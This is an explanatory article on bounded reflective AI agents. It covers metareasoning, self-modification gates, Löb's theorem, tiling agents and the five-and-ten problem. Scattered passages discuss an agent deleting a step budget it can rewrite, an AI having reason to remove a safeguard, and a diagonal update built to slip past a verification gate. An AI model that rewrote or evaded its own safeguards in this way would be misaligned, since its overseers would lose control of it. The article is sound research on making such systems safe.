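# Bounded reflective agents: AI systems that reason about their own reasoning under deliberate limits

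## What a bounded reflective agent is

A bounded reflective agent is an AI design that can inspect, predict and change its own reasoning, but only within limits that its designers set on computation, depth of self-reference and self-modification. "Reflective" is a computer science term and does not imply consciousness. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) uses "computationally reflective" to describe a system that can inspect and modify itself. Most chess programs are bounded because they play against a clock, but they are not reflective because nothing in them describes or could alter their own search. A program free to rewrite any line of its own code at any time would be reflective and, apart from the speed of its hardware, unbounded.

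Software of roughly this kind already exists. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern that many agent systems follow. The agent proposes an update to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and an automated check decides whether to apply it. The check may be a test suite or another AI system acting as reviewer. Because no person is in that loop, its safety depends on what a program can reliably establish about itself and about the version that will replace it. Between 1931 and 1955, logicians proved that no program can establish some of these things, at least when the question is unrestricted. Deliberate limits make some of the answers obtainable, but they also restrict what the agent can do.

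### Where the question came from

Economists were the first to study bounded agents. Herbert Simon pointed out that real economic actors have limited time and ability to deliberate, and he studied agents that stop deliberating once they find a solution that meets a preset standard. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should count the time and effort of deliberating against the value it maximises. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz was using the phrase "bounded optimality" by 1987. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defined a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best program its machine and environment allow.

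The "reflective" part of the term has a separate history in programming languages. In Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-LISP, from the early 1980s, a running program could change its own interpreter. In Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the same period, heuristics produced new heuristics. Amin judges both lineages "rich and ungovernable", and researchers turned to tools that were easier to control. But Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on self-rewriting learning machines from 1987 onwards, and in 2003 he described the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

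The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned the subject into a safety programme. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled self-modification with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves. A property tiles if an agent that has it does not prefer to change it in its successors. A theorem of logic blocked the most direct formalisation of this idea, and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) put the difficulty on the institute's research agenda. The programme is still active, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Demski's motive is practical, because a safeguard is of little use if the AI system later has a reason to remove it.

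### Programs, preferences and self-models

Russell and Subramanian distinguish three things that are ordinarily all called "the agent". The agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does next. The agent program is the code that produces this mapping, and the architecture is the machine that runs the code. At each instant while the program is still computing, the function's output is a null action. Speed is therefore part of the agent's behaviour, and two programs that reach the same answers at different speeds have different agent functions.

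Moser and colleagues treat the program as the basic object. Any finite piece of executable material, such as a checkpoint together with the code that runs it, can be encoded as a natural number *p*. Its behaviour is a function φ_p, which returns an output for a given input, or returns nothing if the program runs forever. Encoding programs as numbers allows a program to take another program, or itself, as input.

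An agent also needs preferences, a ranking of outcomes that guides its choices. To judge changes to the agent, Moser and colleagues use a score *J* over whole programs, and a new program *q* is a strict improvement on *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). They do not require *J* to be computable. How well a program would perform across every situation it could meet is a definite fact, but no finite amount of testing can establish it. The definition also does not guarantee that the ranking in the agent's code matches the score its designers intended.

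The agent is reflective because it has a self-model, which is a description of its own program and behaviour that it uses to make decisions. A copy of its source code that it never reads does not qualify. Self-models range from simple to very detailed. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) describe planners that keep statistics on how their past choices about reasoning turned out, and consult them when deciding how to reason next. They also describe Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that stores a trace of its own reasoning. When it fails to explain an odd event in a story, it examines the trace, works out why the explanation failed and sets itself a learning goal.

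An agent with a perfect model of itself may still not know what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner with limited computing power may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out. An agent reading its own source code is in the same position, because it has the full text but needs time to work out the consequences.

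### Limits of the machine and limits of the design

Some limits come with being physical. Russell and Subramanian observe that a perfectly rational agent, which would take the best available action at every instant, does not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation time. A chess program that searched the whole game would pick the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. An agent's size also limits what it can model. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a detailed model of it. She can examine and alter her own parts because they are ordinary parts of that world.

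Other limits exist only because a designer chose them. Designers can set a budget in advance for the steps in a decision, the length of a proof, or the number of changes the agent considers or makes. They can also limit recursion depth. An agent can reason about its search, about its reasoning about its search, and so on, and a depth limit of one allows only the first of these. Designers can also restrict the kind of change, for example by permitting new search methods but forbidding new goals.

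A step budget is usually a few lines of code, so an agent with permission to rewrite its own code could delete it, whereas no agent can change a physical limit such as the speed of light. A chosen limit therefore holds only if something prevents the agent from rewriting it or the agent has no reason to try.

### A scheduler with a million steps

For example, a program might assign jobs to machines in a workshop each morning, preferring schedules with less total delay, with a budget of one million steps per decision. Ten jobs on a single machine can go in 3,628,800 different orders, so the program could not try them all even at one step per order. Instead, it uses a search routine that tries promising orders and returns the best one it has found when the steps run out. The program may also spend some of its steps checking a replacement for that routine. Those steps can't be used for that day's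 schedule, but a better routine would help every morning afterwards.

| Part | Its job | In the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level reasoner | Works on the task itself | The search routine that orders the jobs |
| Self-model | Describes the agent's own program and behaviour for use in decisions | The routine's source code, with a record of how good its schedules were after so many steps |
| Controller of computation | Chooses which computations to run and when to stop | The code that divides the million steps between searching and checking |
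| Proposer | Generates candidate changes | A component that writes new search routines |
| Gate | Accepts or rejects each candidate, and always halts with an answer | A comparison of old and new routines on past job lists, or a proof checker |
| Fixed core | The parts the agent may not rewrite | The step counter, the gate and the definition of delay |

The controller does what Cox and Raja and others call metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. In their account, information flows up from the object level (monitoring) and decisions flow back down (control). The proposer and the gate are Amin's terms. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a blind search, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as the gate is, so Amin would like the gate to be small and mechanical.

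A gate can fail by accepting a harmful change or by blocking a useful one. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) measures these failures separately, using the rate at which the gate accepts unsafe changes and the rate at which it accepts safe ones. A gate that rejects everything has a perfect score on the first measure but is useless because it also accepts no safe changes.

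Each row of the table describes a role, and one piece of software may fill several. In a system built around a language model, the same model might do the task, propose the changes and review them. Designers can also choose what to put in the fixed core. The scheduler's gate is fixed, but Amin describes towers of interpreters in which even the gate's rules can change, as long as each change passes another gate one level up.

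### Changing oneself as building a successor

Suppose the scheduler accepts a new search routine. It could install the routine, or it could write a complete second scheduler that contains it, start that scheduler and shut itself down. The workshop would get the same schedules either way. Theorists therefore use "successor" for both the agent that acts after a self-modification and a new agent that the first one builds. To an agent inside its environment, its future self is another part of that environment, and Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same.

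Treating self-modification as building a successor simplifies the theory a good deal. Even a one-line patch is a move from program *p* to program *q*, so the gate has to compare two whole programs. Ordinary learning fits the same description. But the two cases still differ in one respect, because an agent that builds a separate successor can keep running and correct it, while an agent that overwrites itself leaves no earlier version to correct mistakes unless the designers kept a backup. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent building a new agent from scratch more directly faces the problem of giving it the same goals than one that delegates to its own future self.

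### What logic rules out

Five classical theorems constrain what the scheduler, or any other program, can establish about itself and its successors.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. One example is never assigning two jobs to one machine at the same hour. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as being under five hundred lines long.

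These results are narrower than they may sound. They rule out a single method that works on every program, and a person or a machine may still prove that one particular scheduler never double-books. They also concern runs of unlimited length. Whether a routine stops within a million steps is easy to decide: run it for a million steps and look. (Strictly, a real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. But one kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 possible states, and nobody can wait for the repeat.)

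Kleene's recursion theorem lets any program use its own complete code as data, without paradox or infinite regress. A program can therefore always have a full self-model, in the sense of a complete copy of its text. In the form that Moser and colleagues give, the theorem says that for any computable transformation *f* of programs, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like its own transformed version, φ_e = φ_f(e). The theorem also permits the diagonal construction, a program built to do the opposite of what some procedure outputs about it. Moser and colleagues use this construction to build a candidate update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

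The remaining two theorems matter to any agent whose gate requires a proof. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving proofs from them. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that a consistent system (one free of contradictions) that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof of its consistency has to come from outside the system.

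By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P. The soundness schema consists of these if-then statements for every sentence P. A system can therefore prove an instance of the schema only for a sentence it already proves, and a system that proved the whole schema would prove every sentence, including the false ones. Gödel's theorem follows as a special case. Let P be "0 = 1". A system that proved its own consistency would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1", and so would prove that 0 = 1.

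A self-modifying agent that relies on proofs cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, so it cannot use a natural argument for trusting its successor. Soares and Fallenstein spell out that argument: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. This limit follows from Löb's theorem and is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered it in 2013.

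### The Vingean principle

The last basic idea is about prediction and is usually illustrated with chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that people become less sure of a chess program's next move as they become more confident that it will win. The programmers' confidence in Deep Blue came from more abstract knowledge of how it searched for moves and what it was searching for.

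An agent judging a more capable successor is in the programmers' position. The Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is that trust in a successor must not depend on predicting its exact actions. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an agent could check in advance what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter in any way. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, sets the goal that an agent should reason reliably about its later versions even when they are far more intelligent than it is.

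A reader commenting under Arbital's entry fairly objects that anyone could, given enough time, predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. The principle therefore holds relative to a time budget. It still applies to a bounded agent, which always has such a budget. The scheduler can run a candidate routine on yesterday's job list and see exactly what comes out, but it cannot do so for every job list that might ever arrive. For those it needs a general claim that does not include the successor's particular actions, such as "for every job list, the routine returns a schedule with no double booking".

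People do the same when they travel. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver going to an unfamiliar city plans the route beforehand but leaves the individual footsteps to be decided on arrival. The principle also applies when an agent isn't changing its code. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that has a model of itself and is deciding whether to think for another minute. It would not continue if it expected to spend that minute trying to lose, but it cannot know what its further thoughts will be without having them.

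## Deciding how long to think

A chess player can estimate whether thinking for another minute is worth the time on the clock. In metareasoning, an agent calculates this. It treats each computation as an action, and runs it only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the time the computation takes.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, so its average value is 8, and an agent that had to decide now would choose A. Now suppose a computation would reveal what B is worth. Half the time, B would turn out to be worth 16 and the agent would switch to it. Otherwise, the agent would keep A and get 10. The average of 16 and 10 is 13, which is 3 more than the agent gets without thinking, so the computation is worth running if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 3. The gain comes entirely from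 the chance that the agent will switch to B. If B could only be worth 0 or 9, revealing its value would be useless, because the agent would choose A either way.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the general definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement in the decision from running it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. In the problem of choosing computations, the states are the agent's beliefs, and the moves are the available computations plus a move that ends deliberation and acts on current beliefs.

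In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) studied the case where every computation reduces utility by the same amount *c*. They proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. In the example above, perfect information is worth 3, so if each computation reduces utility by 0.1, the best policy performs at most 30 computations on average.

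A single run can still go on much longer than the average. Hay and colleagues give the example of choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. Each simulated success or failure of the uncertain option shifts the odds by a factor of two, so a success and a failure cancel out. If simulations use little enough compute, the best policy is to continue whenever the evidence is balanced, and there is a small chance of this happening even after a very large number of steps. A limit fixed in advance therefore can't match that policy exactly, but a high limit loses little because very long runs are exponentially rare.

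The value of a computation also depends on the other options. In another of their examples, an agent has one option worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback whose value it knows. It can examine either uncertain option, which reduces its utility by 0.2. It should examine the first if the fallback is poor and the second if the fallback is worth about 1. A controller therefore can't score each computation in isolation and run the one with the highest score.

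### The regress and how to stop it

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent loses overall if it uses time worth 4 units to work out whether to run a computation with a net value of 1 unit. It could have avoided this loss only by first estimating whether the estimate was worthwhile. That estimate takes time too, as does estimating whether to make it, and so on without end.

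Solving the second level exactly doesn't help much. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that choosing computations is generally harder than the problem they are meant to solve, and that most research settles for greedy or approximate answers. For planning under uncertainty, the extra difficulty is at most polynomial, but an agent without enough computing power to solve the original problem can't solve a harder one either.

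The simplest way to decide how long to think is to follow a fixed rule, such as a chess program's limit on how many moves it looks ahead, or the scheduler's million steps. The rule takes almost no computation to apply, but it makes the scheduler use as many steps on a trivial morning's jobs as on a difficult one.

A learned rule can adjust the amount of reasoning to the problem. *Thinking Economically* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict a rough depth category for each problem, which sets a range for the number of reasoning steps. Most of the extra computation happens during training. But the model predicts the category before it has done any reasoning, so it has little to base the prediction on when the kind of problem is unfamiliar.

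A third approach is the one-step, or myopic, estimate, which values each computation as if it were the last. The agent no longer has to plan whole sequences of thought, but it stops too early. Suppose that revealing option B's value takes two computations, and the first can raise B's expected value from 8 to 9.6 at most. Option A still looks better whatever the first computation shows, so the one-step estimate of that computation's value is zero and the agent stops, although the two together are worth 3 before subtracting the time they take. The agent never thinks for too long, though, because Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy continues, the optimal policy continues too.

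Finally, designers can limit the depth of reflection. With a limit of one, the scheduler can't evaluate how it divides steps between searching and checking, so a wasteful top-level procedure stays in place until a person replaces it. In return, the lower levels keep the steps that higher ones would have used.

### Results in games

The one-step estimate works better in practice than its flaw suggests. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald used it to control a program for the board game Othello, although they showed that the assumption behind it is untenable in general. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function.

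Hay and colleagues tried a less short-sighted approximation, the "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but only about one option at a time. In choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, it clearly outperformed both the myopic policy and UCB1, a standard algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems.

UCB1 was also the basis of UCT, the usual method in Go programs at the time for deciding which games to simulate. Hay and colleagues argue that gambling methods are a poor fit for this decision, because a gambler who pulls a bad lever loses money, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Gambling methods also have no rule for when to stop. They changed a strong Go program, Pachi, to use estimates of the value of information to choose simulations at the root of its search and to decide when to stop, saving any unused simulations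 for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, the changed program won up to 64% of games against the UCT version. Its advantage was largest at about 10,000 simulations per move. With far fewer, stopping early led to poor moves, and with far more, saving simulations helped little.

### How well language models control their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure how long a model thinks by counting the tokens, or word fragments, in that reasoning. The simplest way to limit this is to state a token budget in the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tried this with two open-weight models on school-level maths problems.

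| Reasoning tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used (accuracy) | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 (92.0%) | 397 (97.3%) |
| 512 | 667 (90.0%) | 479 (94.0%) |
| 1,024 | 735 (89.3%) | 565 (96.7%) |

Both models went well over the tightest budget and stayed well under the loosest one. Accuracy hardly changed. The length of the reasoning seems to have depended more on the problem than on the request, and Verma recommends a hard cap in the software that generates the tokens.

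Failures are worse on harder tasks. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open-weight models up to 32,000 tokens for each programming problem. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs used all their tokens on reasoning and never produced an answer. Of these failed runs, 94% contained long stretches of text repeating in a loop. Telling the models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had a substantial effect on only one model, whose share of runs over the limit fell from 36% to 22%.

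Forcing the models to stop worked better. The researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning at a set point, so the model had to answer from its reasoning so far. This raised one model's average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. However, the researchers picked the best cut-off after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would probably gain less. Another model did best with no written reasoning.

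A hard cap on reasoning can also lower accuracy. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a test in which a model had 256 tokens for reasoning and another 256 reserved for its answer. It got 56.0% right, 31 points less than when it answered directly in 256 tokens. It scored the same without the reserved space, so the drop came from the quality of the shortened reasoning and not from a lack of room for the answer.

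*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes several training methods that reward efficient reasoning, including a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck that trains a model to match a length the user specifies. The paper also says that controlling length with ordinary-language instructions is brittle.

All the models in the two studies of stated budgets are small by current standards. Within the Qwen family, Twist and colleagues found that overflow fell sharply as models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the failure rates in these studies are probably a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. The difference between requesting a limit and enforcing one doesn't depend on model size, because a cap in the software that runs the model applies to any model.

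### Choosing the program instead of the action

Twist and colleagues found no single budget that suited every model and task. In the theory of bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian likewise define a good agent relative to its machine and environment.

Their objection to earlier accounts is that they optimise one decision at a time. I. J. Good's ideal agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but finding it may take longer than the decision allows. Within a single decision it is hard to justify settling for a worse line of thought. Over thousands of decisions the justification is easy, because a quick rule that is often slightly wrong may still earn more than a slow one that is always right. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs:

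*l*_opt = argmax_{*l* ∈ *L*_M} *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

Here *M* is the machine, *L*_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. *V* is the expected utility of everything that happens when program *l* runs on that machine in those environments, including the consequences of being slow. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament conditions, so the machine can run a best program even though nobody knows which one it is.

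In their worked case, an agent has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and yields a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. If it runs only the third rule, it finishes in time in 30% of cases, for an expected value of 0.21. If it runs the first and then the second, it has the 0.2 answer from second 2 and the 0.5 answer from second 7, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the second rule alone also gives 0.25, and no sequence does better. If the deadline is known, the best program is simply the best single rule that finishes in time.

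Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter, where neural networks read addresses and each new letter arrives at an unpredictable time. Slower networks were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster machine may need a different program. The asymptotic version tolerates a constant factor. A program *l* qualifies if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every complexity *n* > *n*₀,

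*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**)

where *V*\* is the worst result over environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times faster. In other words, faster hardware is all the program needs to match any rival in hard enough environments.

On a faster machine, one program can cope with many kinds of time pressure. It runs a series of other programs, the first suited to a deadline of one time unit, the next to two units, then four, and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. When it is interrupted, the unfinished run may have wasted half of the total time, and the runs before the last completed one may have used up to half of the rest. A machine four times faster makes up for both losses. To know when to stop, the program still needs either a signal that the deadline has come or a preset standard for a good enough answer.

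The designer, not the agent, does this optimising, and the agent's code need not contain the designer's utility function. In the mail sorter, an algorithm sets the order of the networks before the first letter arrives. This ends the regress while the agent is running, because the agent simply executes its program. But the designer's search for the best program also takes time, which the formula does not count.

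The solution fits less well when the agent can change itself. Russell and Subramanian point out that a learning agent whose program is too small may have no stable optimum and would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete. It would then need its own way to decide when a rewrite was worth the effort.

### The reflective tower

An agent needs access to its own reasoning to rewrite it, and each level of reasoning it can access seems to need another level above it. Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-Lisp shows how a finite machine can handle this regress.

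An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, wrote the interpreter for 3-Lisp in 3-Lisp, so it needs an interpreter of its own, which needs another, and so on. The language is therefore defined as an infinite tower of identical interpreters with the user's program at the bottom. A program can include "reflective" procedures, which run one level up, as part of the interpreter. Each receives the expression the interpreter was about to process, the current values of the variables, and a description of what remains to be done with the result. It can inspect and change all of these, then let the computation resume.

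A computer can't run infinitely many interpreters, but it doesn't need to, because it can skip the levels that only run the standard interpreter code. In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières (1983) calls these levels "boring". In an ordinary program, every level above the first is boring, so a conventional implementation can run the program directly. The machine needs one real interpreter between itself and the program if the user's code reaches the first interpreter level, and two if it reaches the second.

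The machine usually can't determine in advance how many levels a program will need. It can start with the minimum and, if the program goes higher, restart the computation with one more interpreter between itself and the program. This works for any program that needs a finite number of levels. A better method is to work out what state the next level would be in if it had been running all along, and continue from there without restarting. Each added level typically slows the program by orders of magnitude, so an agent also needs a lot of computation to simulate itself.

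The machine therefore also needs to come back down. Smith calculated that an implementation that could only climb would, after the first reflective step, climb about six more levels for every later operation. In his solution, the machine stays as low in the tower as possible and drops a level whenever the user's code no longer needs it at the current one. des Rivières warns that dropping down is not safe in every reflective language, because code running at a higher level may have left behind a "time bomb" that goes off later. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) later described the whole tower without using reflection.

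3-Lisp shows that a program can have unlimited access to its own interpreter without unlimited hardware. A designer could also cap the number of levels a program may climb, which would limit the slowdown from added levels. But the tower doesn't help determine when climbing is worth the extra time. It also depends on an implementation that the 3-Lisp program can't rewrite, which is a simple case of a fixed core.

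### Whether the top level can be justified

However many levels of its own reasoning an agent examines, it has not examined the procedure it used for the last examination. Contributors to an online forum on AI alignment have debated whether an agent can ever justify that procedure.

The sceptic in the debate imagines an agent that stops acting to improve its decision procedure and quickly finds a much faster one. Encouraged, it builds a second procedure to decide when to make such improvements, then a third to improve the second. It is still adding levels when a fast, stupid predator eats it. An agent that stops sooner survives, but it can't fully explain why it spent its time as it did. It followed a procedure because the procedure had a good record, and it trusted the record because of some further procedure for comparing records. This chain of reasons ends at a procedure that the agent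 never compared with any other, and which is likely to be the crudest because it has the widest scope and the fewest resources.

One reply is that the agent doesn't need separate levels. It could apply a single decision procedure to that procedure itself, so that anything the agent learned about deciding would also improve its decisions about deciding. The sceptic answers that any procedure capable of this must contain many smaller steps, and it can't run in full to choose each one. This seems right for a bounded agent, because a procedure that called itself in full at every step would never finish.

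Other contributors appeal to diminishing returns. Engineers tune the settings of a learning system, sometimes with another program, but they rarely tune that program, because each extra level multiplies the computation required and tends to add less benefit. This practice is sensible, but it generalises from experience, and nobody has proved that another level will always be a waste of time.

The best reply is for designers to prove something about the top level from outside the agent. They could make the top level a small, fixed algorithm that learns how best to use the rest of the agent's computer. They could then prove a regret bound for the algorithm, which limits how much worse it does than the best available strategy across a class of environments. The agent's trust in its top level would then rest on a theorem instead of a track record. The theorem still assumes that the real world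 belongs to that class, just as bounded optimality assumes the set **E**, and the top level does not test that assumption.

Designers may spend years on a proof about a procedure that an agent has to run in a second, and the agent doesn't have to repeat the proof each time it decides. The sceptic, who also doubts that outsiders can assess a powerful AI system any better than it can assess itself, overlooks this difference in time. The sceptic argues that if people can assess the system by some standard, the system should be able to assess itself by the same standard, and that if it can't, neither can they.

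## Predicting one's own behaviour

An agent can have its complete source code and still be unable to predict its own decision by running that code, because the run takes too many steps.

Suppose the scheduler uses all of its million steps to choose a schedule, and first tries to predict its choice. Simulating one step of a program takes at least one step, so a full simulation would use the whole budget and leave no steps for acting on the result. If the simulation were part of the decision, the simulated scheduler would also start by simulating a scheduler, and so on, and none of them would ever start scheduling the jobs. The scheduler can only simulate something smaller than itself, such as a search routine that needs 100,000 steps.

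A learning agent has the same problem with its hypotheses. It might treat every 20-bit program as a possible model of the world and run each one for up to 1,000 steps. Running all of the roughly one million programs could then take the agent about a billion steps, so 1,000 steps is far too few for any one of them to simulate the agent.

Two agents can also get stuck trying to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine the players as programs that know each other's source code. If each runs the other's code to see what it will play, neither ever finishes.

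A proof can sometimes replace a simulation, but no method of prediction works on every agent. For any predictor, the diagonal construction gives an agent that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it forecasts. If the predictor finishes within the agent's budget, its forecast is wrong. If it takes longer, the agent has to act without the forecast, which may be right but comes too late to use. An observer with a larger budget can therefore sometimes predict an agent that can't predict itself.

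An agent that simply wants the larger payoff can face the same problem as one designed to be contrary. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would switch to the second, and an agent that knew it would choose the second would switch back. A deterministic agent therefore cannot both know its choice here and choose the better option.

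### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning about its own choice can also lead an agent to a bad decision that confirms itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it values is money. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple program for such an agent. For a limited time, it searches for a proof of a sentence of this form:

(A = 5 → U = *x*) and (A = 10 → U = *y*)

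Here A is the agent's choice and U is the money it receives. If the agent finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. The universe is another short program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it looks as if the search must fail and leave it with $10.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

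1. Suppose the agent's formal system proves P. The search finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took the 5 and got 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent did not take the 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can go through this reasoning itself, since it has the code of both programs, and so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
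5. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof is valid, but P is true only because the agent acted on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find such a proof. Switching to probabilities doesn't automatically help either. The expected value of taking the $10 is an average over the cases where the agent takes it, so if the agent is certain that it won't, the formula divides zero by zero.

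The problem arises when an agent compares actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents avoid it because they only need a proof that the action they take achieves the goal. A statement about an action the agent takes can't be true merely because its "if" part is false. An agent that accepts any action worth more than a fixed amount avoids the problem for the same reason, but someone has to choose the amount. With a threshold of $7 it takes the $10, but with a threshold of $4 it may take the $5.

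An agent with a fallback is again vulnerable to spurious proofs. It sticks to the fallback unless it can prove that another action is better, which requires proving what the fallback would have yielded. If the fallback is the $10 bill, a spurious proof can lead the agent to reject it. A gate that keeps the current program unless it can prove that a replacement would do better has the same structure, so the problem is also relevant to self-modification.

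Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show a gap in the theory. They are not worried that future machines will fail to pick up the larger bill. People find the choice easy, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of what "if I took the other one" means for an agent that can work out that it won't.

### Repairs and their costs

A real agent is never quite certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail, but this uncertainty does not solve the five-and-ten problem. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces such a problem, the usual proof can still work within that 95%. The uncertainty can also produce silly expectations. An agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then associate turning right with everything else that damaged circuits might do, so it would always turn left.

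Forced exploration is more promising. The agent occasionally takes every action, at moments it can't predict, and learns from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. But the agent then has to take actions it expects to be bad, and it needs many similar problems to learn from. It also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee or punish a one-off random theft, so exploration would make stealing look profitable, even though the agent would lose the job if it stole as a regular policy.

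Ordering the proof search takes less computation. If the agent looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple version, because the true payoffs have short proofs from the universe's code. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can fail when the universe must finish a long computation before it pays the larger amount. The natural proof has to cover that computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof ignores that branch and stays about as short as before. A search that starts with short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the slow branch pays $0 instead of $10, the agent may take the right bill for a spurious reason, so a good choice in a test doesn't establish that the search is sound. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives another case where proof length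 fails to separate real consequences from spurious ones, even when the agent's search has a length limit.

Before comparing payoffs, the agent could instead look for a proof that it will not take some action, and immediately take that action if it finds one. Slepnev calls this playing chicken. Suppose the proof system could prove that taking the 10 yields 0. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking the 10 yields 10. Together these would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would find that proof and take the 10, making the theorem false. A sound system never proves anything false, so it can't prove the spurious claim that taking the 10 yields 0.

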